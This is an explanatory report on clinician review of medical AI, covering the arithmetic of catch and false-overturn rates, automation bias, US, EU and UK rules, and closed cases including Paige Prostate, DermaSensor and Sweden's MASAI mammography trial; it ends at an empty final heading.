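# Closed cases of medical AI with a clinician in the loop: oversight arrangements, outcomes and whether review catches AI errors

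## What counts as a closed case, and how a clinician's review can succeed or fail

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that reads scans, estimates a patient's risk, drafts notes and messages, or suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Most current uses have a "clinician in the loop", meaning that a qualified health professional must review the output, or make the decision, before the output affects the patient. For example, a radiologist looks again at a mammogram that a program has scored, or a doctor reads a drafted note before signing it. In autonomous use, the output takes effect for at least some patients without a clinician reviewing their case.

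How well such review works is easiest to study in closed cases, where the record is complete. A closed case is a medical AI system, or a dispute about one, that has reached a formal end point on record. The term is a working label with no legal standing. Four kinds of end point count: a regulator authorises a product for sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does; researchers complete a clinical trial; a regulator finishes a test programme; or a company settles a complaint about its product. An example of a finished test programme is the second phase of the AI Airlock, which Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). A pilot that is still running counts as open, however much has been written about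 it.

Cases are usually closed on some question other than whether the reviewer caught the AI's errors. A trial compares patients treated with and without the AI, so it tests the software and the reviewer together. A settlement ends an allegation. An authorisation depends on the legal standard for sale, which in the United States often requires little new clinical evidence. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examined the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Some 97% had come by the "510(k)" route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Of the 717 radiology devices with summary documents, 56 (8%) had undergone testing with a human in the loop and 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing. The summaries may omit some testing,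 so the true figures could be higher. Even a test with a human operator may not measure the catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects, because a manufacturer can compare radiologists' accuracy with and without the software but not examine how they responded to its errors.

Evidence about patient outcomes is even scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials, and only three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found the registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they probably missed trials that those pages do not cite, but the gap between the number of devices authorised and the number tested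 is too wide for missed trials to explain much of it.

### Forms of review

"A clinician reviews it" can describe different jobs. In the strictest form, the clinician approves each output before anything happens, and may edit or reject it. In a second read, the clinician assesses a case that the AI or a colleague has already assessed. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, reserve the term "human in the loop" for arrangements in which staff see the output first and decide whether and how to use it.

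Another arrangement saves clinician time by sending the clinician only flagged cases, where the software is uncertain or the patient meets a preset criterion. The software's output is used without review in all other cases, so for those patients its use is autonomous. Clinicians can't correct errors in cases they don't see, so how safe the arrangement is depends largely on the flagging rule.

A third possibility is live supervision, where a clinician follows, for example, the AI's conversation with a patient and can stop it. This is on the border of the definition because the patient may read the AI's words at the same time as the supervisor. To intervene in time, the supervisor has to recognise an error within seconds.

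Finally, a clinician may audit all or a sample of the AI's actions afterwards. An audit can lead to fixes that help later patients, but it helps the patient in question only if the harm is still reversible when the auditor reviews the case. Poursoltan and colleagues call this "human on the loop", a term they also apply to the escalation of flagged cases. They also describe silent deployment, in which the software runs on real patients but nobody treating them sees its output. This involves no review, but it lets a hospital measure how often the AI is wrong before clinicians' reactions can affect the count.

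### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers settle whether review reduces errors. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the rate of false overturns, that is, the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Assume that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. Then

errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

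The first term is the AI's mistakes that slip past. The second is the mistakes that the reviewer adds.

If an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases (*e*), it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them (*c*) corrects 30 and misses 20. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs (*f*), that adds 19 new errors. The total falls from 50 to 39, a reduction of only 22%. Review stops helping when the new errors equal the corrected ones, at *f* = *ec*/(1 − *e*), which here is 30/950, or about 3.2%.

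Hospitals can rarely observe *c* or *f* directly, because someone would have to establish the right answer for each case. They can use the computer log to calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of outputs the reviewer accepts, or its complement, the overturn rate, which is the share the reviewer changes, for better or worse. Neither rate is a good substitute for *c* and *f*. In the table, the AI and the 1,000 cases stay the same and only the reviewer differs.

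| Reviewer | Catch rate | False overturn rate | Agreement rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Worked example | 60% | 2% | 95.1% | 39 |
| Same reviewer, less alert | 30% | 2% | 96.6% | 54 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 0 |

A reviewer who approves every AI output has the highest possible agreement rate but corrects no errors. Perfect and mediocre reviewers look almost identical in the log. When a mediocre reviewer becomes less attentive, the agreement rate rises, but so do errors, to more than the AI would have made alone.

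Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about live systems, where close agreement with a risk score or light editing of a draft may reflect either an accurate AI or a careless reader. They propose adjudication, in which someone checks each disagreement to see who was right. In one study they cite, of AI models extracting quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human abstractors, so a hospital that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have badly underestimated the AI's accuracy.

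The formula counts every error equally, although a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A reviewer who catches 30 cancers the AI missed but adds 40 false alarms fails this simple test and may still be well worth having. The formula also wrongly treats *c* and *f* as fixed properties of a reviewer.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse because there is too little time to weigh other information. Experiments that plant errors in the machine's output can measure the size of the effect.

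Declining vigilance is a related problem. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes how people monitor highly reliable systems poorly, so that clinicians grow less watchful when an AI rarely errs and miss the few errors it does make. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* similarly says that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because users may scrutinise outputs less as they get used to accurate ones. The agency presents this as a tendency to plan for and does not quantify it. If the agency is right, a catch rate that a manufacturer measures at launch could be out of date a year or two later and need measuring again.

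Besides the psychological pull towards agreement, a doctor might have practical reasons to go along with an AI tool without believing it. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may put the patient through needless care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and, if the AI proves right, facing liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

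Some errors are also hard to see. According to *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI note-taking, omissions and shifts of emphasis are not always apparent from the text the clinician has to check. A clinician can see a wrong dose on the page, but has to remember a symptom to notice that the software left it out.

False overturns have a different cause, algorithm aversion, which is the habit of distrusting and overriding a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Members of the same profession can accept wrong outputs on some tasks and reject correct ones on others.

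### What the rules ask for now

American law uses the clinician's review mainly to help decide which software is regulated as a medical device. Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace, so a program that reads mammograms is a device however well its recommendations are explained. It must work from medical information of the kind found in records and guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. In its non-binding January 2026 guidance on these criteria, the FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the last one, because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review. That criterion concerns whether the software makes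 review possible, not whether a busy doctor actually does it. The FDA may go further. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper issued in August 2026 contemplated assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed.

The European Union has the most explicit oversight requirements, but they do not apply yet. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed these requirements. The European Commission's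 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Medical devices fall under the later date, as the law firm Cobalt explains.

Britain has no comparable article. AI with a medical purpose counts as a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and independent bodies assess medium- and high-risk products before sale. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor products in use and report serious incidents. The government's summary of the framework, *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), lists no specific duty for a clinician to review AI output. In October 2025 the law firm Bird & Bird noted that Britain had not yet made any binding change to adapt the device regulations to AI, though a National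 Commission has since been considering reform.

### The dispute over clinician review

Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed literature from 2018 to mid-2025 and concluded that clinicians working with AI make more accurate diagnoses and fewer errors than either clinicians or AI alone. They reason that software is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, while the clinician knows the patient's circumstances and can tell when a recommendation does not fit. They would match the arrangement to the risk, with a clinician verifying each output in cancer screening and the physician in full command in intensive care. However, their narrative review did not pool results or extract data in a standard way, and it excluded studies devoted solely to fully automated AI, so it gives rather weak support to the claim that clinicians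 with AI do better than AI alone. The American Medical Association supports physician involvement as a matter of principle; its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop".

Some critics think clinician review is too weak a safeguard for how much depends on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians at the limits of their time can care for patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex software, and that it shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. Rawan Abulibdeh and co-authors go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), and call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall unevenly across groups of patients, and that it is unrealistic to expect a reviewer to be always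 available in poorer countries with very large patient loads. They want the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear liability, and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful ones. These arguments are about institutions and do not show that patients would be safer without the reviewer. Under the formula, even a catch rate of 20% is a gain if false overturns are rare enough.

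A second group of critics wants to remove the reviewer from at least some tasks. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that they rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans and AI improved results where humans outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI outperformed humans. They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone.

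For example, suppose the reviewer from the worked example stays the same but the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The AI now makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer misses 4 of them and adds about 20 new ones, so review more than doubles the total. This reviewer would reduce the total only if the false overturn rate were below about 0.6%.

It is much less certain that real reviewers behave that way. Most of the evidence for the argument comes from simulated cases, as its proponents concede. A few recent studies still found physicians matching or beating AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone outperformed humans using the same AI, but adds that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative system, so practice might close some of the gap. Two of the four proponents also have money at stake. Neal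 Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

Others take a position between these camps and would keep the reviewer but change the conditions of review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for review that protects patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. Knowledge and time affect whether a clinician can recognize a wrong output. Without authority and the ability to intervene, a clinician who notices an error still can't stop it from reaching the patient.

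## Two US authorisations that left the decision with the doctor: Paige Prostate and DermaSensor

Paige Prostate and DermaSensor both help detect cancer, and doctors are free to ignore their results. A pathologist uses Paige Prostate to check a biopsy slide they have just read. A family doctor uses DermaSensor to help decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion to a dermatologist. Before the FDA authorised the products, doctors judged the same cases with and without each one, so the FDA's files on them contain more evidence about human review than its files on most AI devices.

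### The De Novo route

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, the highest, and can't use the 510(k) route because nothing equivalent is on sale. In a De Novo request, the manufacturer asks the agency to move the device to a lower class. The FDA grants the request if the lower class's controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Otherwise the device stays in class III.

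General controls apply to all devices, while special controls are specific to a type of class II device. The FDA lists performance standards, patient registries, special labelling and surveillance after sale as examples of special controls. A De Novo decision creates a new device type, so its special controls also apply to later products of that type. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024) point out in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* that later manufacturers can then use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with the first one.

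### Paige Prostate

On 21 September 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate for marketing, the first time it had done so for an AI system in pathology. The software classifies each scanned slide from a prostate needle biopsy as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single point where it rates cancer most likely. It does not measure or grade tumours.

According to *Paige Prostate*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, the pathologist must examine the whole slide and settle on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" before switching on the software's output. If the software has flagged a slide on which the pathologist did not find cancer, it prompts the pathologist to look again, starting at the marked point. The pathologist may then change the diagnosis, order more stains or ask a colleague. No prompt appears when the pathologist has found cancer and the software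 hasn't.

This order gives some protection against automation bias, since the pathologist has already committed to an opinion. The mark also points to tissue that the pathologist can inspect. Neither feature helps much if pathologists begin to skim slides because they expect the software to catch what they miss.

In the reader study, 16 pathologists, 14 of them generalists, each read 527 slides, of which 171 contained cancer. They diagnosed each slide without the software and then immediately again with it. They could not order extra stains, but they could defer a diagnosis, which was counted as a positive result. Average sensitivity, the share of cancer slides that a pathologist called positive, rose from 89.5% to 96.8% with the software. Specificity, the share of benign slides that a pathologist cleared, went from 88.4% to 89.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

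The gain varied widely between readers. One generalist's sensitivity rose from 73.1% to 97.1%, while one of the two prostate specialists went from 93.6% to 94.2%. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially smaller in practice. Pathologists normally order further tests when in doubt, and a man with prostate cancer often has it in several of his 12 to 14 biopsy samples, so a pathologist who misses it in one may still find it in another. The company had also deliberately chosen slides with very little tumour for half of the cancer set.

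#### What the changed diagnoses leave out

The FDA summary includes a count of how pathologists changed their diagnoses after seeing the software's output. Of the 171 cancer slides, the average pathologist missed 18 when working alone. With the output, he or she changed 2.75 of those to "cancer" and 10.56 to "defer", and left 4.69 unchanged. Most of the improvement therefore came from deferred diagnoses, which further tests would have to settle. The average pathologist also wrongly changed 0.75 cancer slides to "no cancer". On the 356 benign slides, he or she dropped 9.75 false suspicions and added 6.

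These counts group slides by whether they had cancer but not by whether the software was right, so nobody can use them to calculate how often review caught the software's errors.

A rough calculation illustrates why the reader study's 96.8% sensitivity doesn't show how often pathologists caught cancers that the software missed. In a separate test of the software alone, it called 9 of 311 cancer slides benign. At that rate, it would have missed about 5 of the 171 in the reader study, where the average pathologist using it missed 5.44. Those may be almost exactly the slides that the software missed, in which case pathologists caught 0% of its missed cancers. Alternatively, pathologists may have caught 100% of them by correctly overruling the software on all 5, while dismissing 5.44 cancers that it had correctly flagged.

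The company's published paper covers a larger version of the study, with 18 pathologists and 610 slides. According to the paper's abstract in CAP Today (2024), the software had correctly classified every slide on which a pathologist corrected a diagnosis. This is roughly what one would expect, because wrong advice seldom prompts a pathologist to correct a mistake. The result does not cover slides on which wrong advice misled a pathologist or the pathologist resisted it.

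The FDA nevertheless relied on the pathologist as a safeguard. RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database* reports that the agency believes a qualified pathologist, using clinical information and other tests where needed, reduces the risk from the software's false results. The special controls require labelling that describes the software as an aid, a warning about situations where it may fail, and a study of users with and without it. They do not require a separate analysis of the software's errors or any study after authorisation.

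#### Use since 2021

Outside researchers have tested the software on ordinary cases. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* reports results for 600 specimens from 100 consecutive patients. The software's sensitivity was 99% and its specificity 93%, with 27 benign specimens flagged as suspicious. Specificity per patient was lower, at 78%, because each extra specimen is another chance of a false flag. Pathologists would have to dismiss or investigate a false flag in about one in five men without cancer.

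In Britain, pathologists at three NHS trusts used the Paige Prostate Suite, which also covers grading, in their routine work on biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, reports that they updated the initial diagnosis or grade in 5% of cases. That figure does not show how many of the updates were correct. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review from October 2026, judges the evidence on AI for prostate slides to be stronger for supervised use than for a general benefit to patients.

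Paige Prostate appears to have passed to Tempus, a US health technology company. Tempus lists the reader study paper by Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023) among its publications and has publicised the NHS results.

### DermaSensor

DermaSensor is for doctors with far less training in the task. The handheld device shines pulses of light into a skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. It displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the latter with a score from 1 to 10, where a higher score means a closer resemblance to known cancers. The result doesn't point the doctor to anything to inspect, as a mark on a slide does.

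The FDA granted the De Novo request for DermaSensor on 12 January 2024. The label, which Innolitics reproduces with the decision summary, allows physicians who are not dermatologists to use the device on patients aged 40 or over to help decide whether to refer them. The physician must already consider the lesion suspicious, so the device is not for screening. Physicians must not use the result to confirm a diagnosis or as the sole basis for one.

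#### The device on its own

In the main study, DERM-SUCCESS, 30 primary care physicians at 22 sites in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients. They did not see the device's results, and they biopsied every lesion. Pathologists found 224 cancers, a total that includes some severely abnormal moles. The study is unrelated to DERM, a British skin tool that the NHS uses.

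The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers, compared with 83.0% for the physicians' own assessments. But its specificity was only 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the physicians, so it flagged almost four in five harmless lesions. The FDA accepted this because it considered a missed cancer, especially a melanoma, much worse than a needless referral, and because the physician would also weigh other information.

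The device returned "Monitor" for 291 lesions, of which 10 (3.4%) were cancers. Five of the 10 were melanomas, the most dangerous of the three cancers it looks for. Among lesions with a score of 2, which the device labels "Investigate Further", 3.3% were cancers, compared with 61.3% of those with a score of 10. A doctor who ignores the score and goes by the label would therefore monitor the first group and investigate lesions with a score of 2, although the risk of cancer is about the same.

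The score is not very stable, however. When physicians rescanned the same lesions, scores from 1 to 8 stayed the same less than 37.5% of the time. Repeat scans agreed on "Monitor" only 46% of the time, compared with about 95% for "Investigate Further". A doctor therefore has less reason to trust a reassuring result than a worrying one.

#### Doctors with the device

Three further studies tested whether physicians made better referral decisions with the device, using photographs of lesions instead of patients. In the study that covered all three cancers, physicians saw each lesion twice in random order, once with the device's result and once without. In the other two, they made a decision, saw the result and decided again, which is closer to the intended use.

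| Reader study | Physicians | Cancers / harmless lesions | Sensitivity without → with | Specificity without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cancers | 108 | 25 / 25 | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% |
| Pigmented lesions | 77 | 69 / 67 | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% |
| Suspected melanoma | 118 | 50 / 50 | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% |

Physicians using the device referred more cancers in every study, but also more harmless lesions. They could have done so simply by referring more readily, without any better judgement. To check for this, the studies used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well someone tells cancers from harmless lesions whatever their threshold for referral. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the device, the score rose from 0.708 to 0.762 in the study of all three cancers, from 0.630 to 0.671 for suspected melanoma,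 and from 0.702 to only 0.717 for pigmented lesions. Physicians' judgement therefore improved modestly, and part of the extra detection came from a greater readiness to refer.

#### Following and resisting wrong results

The averages do put some limits on how often physicians rejected the device's false alarms. Physicians using the device in the 108-physician study referred 67.6% of harmless lesions. If it wrongly flagged 79.3% of harmless lesions, as it did in DERM-SUCCESS, they rejected between 15% and 41% of its false alarms. The lower figure assumes that the device had flagged every harmless lesion they referred, and the higher one assumes that they referred every harmless lesion it had not flagged. Most false alarms therefore still ended in a referral, though physicians would have referred many of those lesions anyway.

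Physicians also overruled the device when it was right. It missed 4.5% of cancers in DERM-SUCCESS, whereas physicians using it in the other study failed to refer 8.6%. If its accuracy was the same in both studies, physicians declined to refer at least 4 in every 100 cancers despite a correct warning. In that case, they would have had higher sensitivity if they had always followed the device, but they would also have made even more needless referrals. These averages don't show how often physicians caught the most dangerous error, a "Monitor" result on a cancer, and the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

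The pigmented-lesion study comes closer to a direct answer. Among cancers, the FDA summary reports 248 decisions that physicians correctly changed from "do not refer" to "refer" after seeing the result, and 49 that they wrongly changed the other way. The agency treats this ratio of about five to one as evidence of an overall benefit. The 49 look like automation bias, since physicians had correctly decided to refer a cancer and then changed their minds, presumably after seeing "Monitor". Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how often physicians saw a wrong "Monitor" and referred the patient anyway. The ratio also excludes harmless lesions. Across 77 physicians and 67 such lesions, the fall in specificity amounts to roughly 550 more unnecessary referrals.

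An average can also hide patients for whom the device made matters worse. In the same study, physicians' sensitivity for melanoma, again counting severely abnormal moles, rose from 68.8% to 75.4% overall with the device. For patients with skin type IV, a medium-brown type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, it fell from 72.7% to 57.8%. That drop is based on only two lesions, far too few for a conclusion about skin type. But a wrong "Monitor" result on one of them could explain it, which would mean that many physicians accepted the same wrong result.

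#### The price of more referrals

The reader studies used an artificial mix of cases in which about half of the lesions were cancers, compared with 14.2% in DERM-SUCCESS. At the DERM-SUCCESS rate, 1,000 suspicious lesions would include 142 cancers and 858 harmless lesions. If the results of the 108-physician study held, doctors with the device would refer about 13 more cancers and about 101 more harmless lesions than without it, or nearly eight needless referrals for each extra cancer.

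Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens after the referral. A dermatologist may dismiss a harmless lesion at a glance, without a biopsy, and an early melanoma among the 13 could justify many unnecessary appointments. But Venkatesh and colleagues cite an average wait of 35 days to see a dermatologist, and more referrals could lengthen it for everyone, including people with cancer. They also note that MelaFind, an earlier melanoma device for dermatologists, had a specificity of about 10% and was discontinued by its maker partly because it led to unnecessary biopsies.

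DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) suggests that using the device could avoid further evaluation of 20.7% of suspicious lesions. That would require doctors who currently refer every suspicious lesion and who would not refer any for which the device showed "Monitor". In the reader studies, however, physicians referred more harmless lesions with the device than without it.

#### Conditions and present status

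In the closing part of its summary, also on Innolitics, the FDA lists among its uncertainties that doctors might rely on the device differently in practice, and it names surveillance after sale as one of the remedies. It also required the company to test the device further in under-represented groups, as Venkatesh and colleagues report; 97.1% of the DERM-SUCCESS patients were white. Such testing can show whether the device is accurate on darker skin, but it would not measure how often doctors notice its errors unless the company also recorded doctors' decisions before and after they saw its result.

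Doctors may well rely on the device more as they use it. *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (Ferris, Jaklitsch and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 108-physician study, reports that physicians made 53.4% of their referral decisions with high confidence when they used the device, up from 36.8% without it. Some of that confidence was justified, since sensitivity also improved, but a confident doctor has less reason to check a decision again.

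DermaSensor went on sale in the United States in May 2024. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on lesions that patients in dermatology clinics had picked out themselves. The company puts specificity for patient-selected lesions at 61%, about three times the DERM-SUCCESS figure. The device's label doesn't cover that use, however, and the result provides little evidence about how family doctors respond to the device.

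In March 2026 the FDA (2026) moved two types of melanoma-detection device from class III to class II. Their makers can now use the 510(k) route too, so competition may increase.

In October 2025 the company began a voluntary recall because some devices might not meet specifications, which could lead to incorrect results or delayed referrals. RegDataLab (2025) lists nine affected units and the recall as ongoing. A doctor using one of these units would have had trouble noticing the fault, because an incorrect "Monitor" result looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

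## Breast screening in Sweden: the completed MASAI trial

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is the first completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University ran it inside Sweden's national programme, which invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial mainly aimed to find out whether software could safely take over the second reading for most women. It also followed the women for two years and counted the cancers found after a normal result, which the studies of Paige Prostate and DermaSensor did not do.

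### Who read what

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two arms. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The second could see the first's assessment, as is usual in that region.

In the AI arm, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the program could also mark suspicious spots, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and switched them on. The program labelled about the top 1% "extra high risk", and the researchers told radiologists to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false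 alarm. In both arms radiologists made the final decision, and they could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

Sixteen radiologists took part, nearly all with more than five years' experience. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which arm's mammograms to read.

MASAI's designers deliberately let radiologists see the AI's risk score before reading the mammogram, unlike the designers of Paige Prostate. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted to take advantage of the bias the AI introduces. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scored mammograms should raise fewer false alarms on them, and should look harder at high-scored ones. However, a low score could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer.

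### What happened to the women

The researchers first checked safety after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have halted the trial if the AI arm's detection rate had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control arm, and they continued the trial.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported on everyone screened. Radiologists in the AI arm found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) than those in the control arm and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women.

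Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women.

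| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% CI) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
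| Specificity (95% CI) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

Researchers use interval cancers to judge a screening method because these cancers tend to be aggressive and deaths take many years to accumulate. Lång told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for breast cancer mortality. MASAI has not reported on deaths.

Interval cancers can also occur without a reading mistake, because some grow quickly between visits and dense tissue hides others. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied to MASAI's control arm, a more careful reader might have caught about 29 of the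 93 interval cancers, and even perfect reading would have left about 64.

### Why "not worse" is the result

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing possible extra interval cancers against the saving in radiologists' work. With 93 cases in the control arm, 20% more would be about 112.

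The AI arm had 82 interval cancers, but chance strongly affects numbers this small, so the test depends on the confidence interval. The interval cancer rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the rate in the control arm, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data therefore fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed the test because that whole range lies below 1.20, though only just. To prove that it reduces interval cancers, the whole range would have needed to be below 1.00. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 41% of the time.

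The trial's best single estimate is that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but this difference between its two arms isn't statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues wrote that their study "was not powered to show superiority", as Hall (2026) quotes them in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the reduction non-significant. Many headlines nonetheless presented the reduction as a finding, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Hall (2026), introducing *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrote of "significant decreases".

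The AI arm also had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers, with 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 larger than 2 cm against 48, and 43 of the aggressive subtypes against 59. The same caution applies to these differences, which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive.

The rise in sensitivity, by contrast, is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI arm and 262 of 355 in the control arm. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen far more. Leaving chance aside, the other 65 or so would have been found at the next screening round or later, or would never have troubled the woman at all. Finding a cancer that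 would never have caused trouble is overdiagnosis, and it raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one does.

The evidence from cancer types is mixed. Radiologists in each arm found three low-grade "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. They found 16 aggressive "triple-negative" invasive cancers in the AI arm and 6 in the control arm. But the largest increase by grade was in grade I invasive cancers, the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI arm and 67 in the control arm. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help settle the matter because cancers that were merely found earlier with AI should be missing from it.

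MASAI is still good evidence that clinics like the one in Malmö can read most mammograms once instead of twice without harming women, which would save time where radiologists are scarce. Many Swedish regions have started using the method, according to Lund University. The trial is weaker evidence for the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. It also covered only one screening round and one make of mammography machine.

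### What the radiologist added

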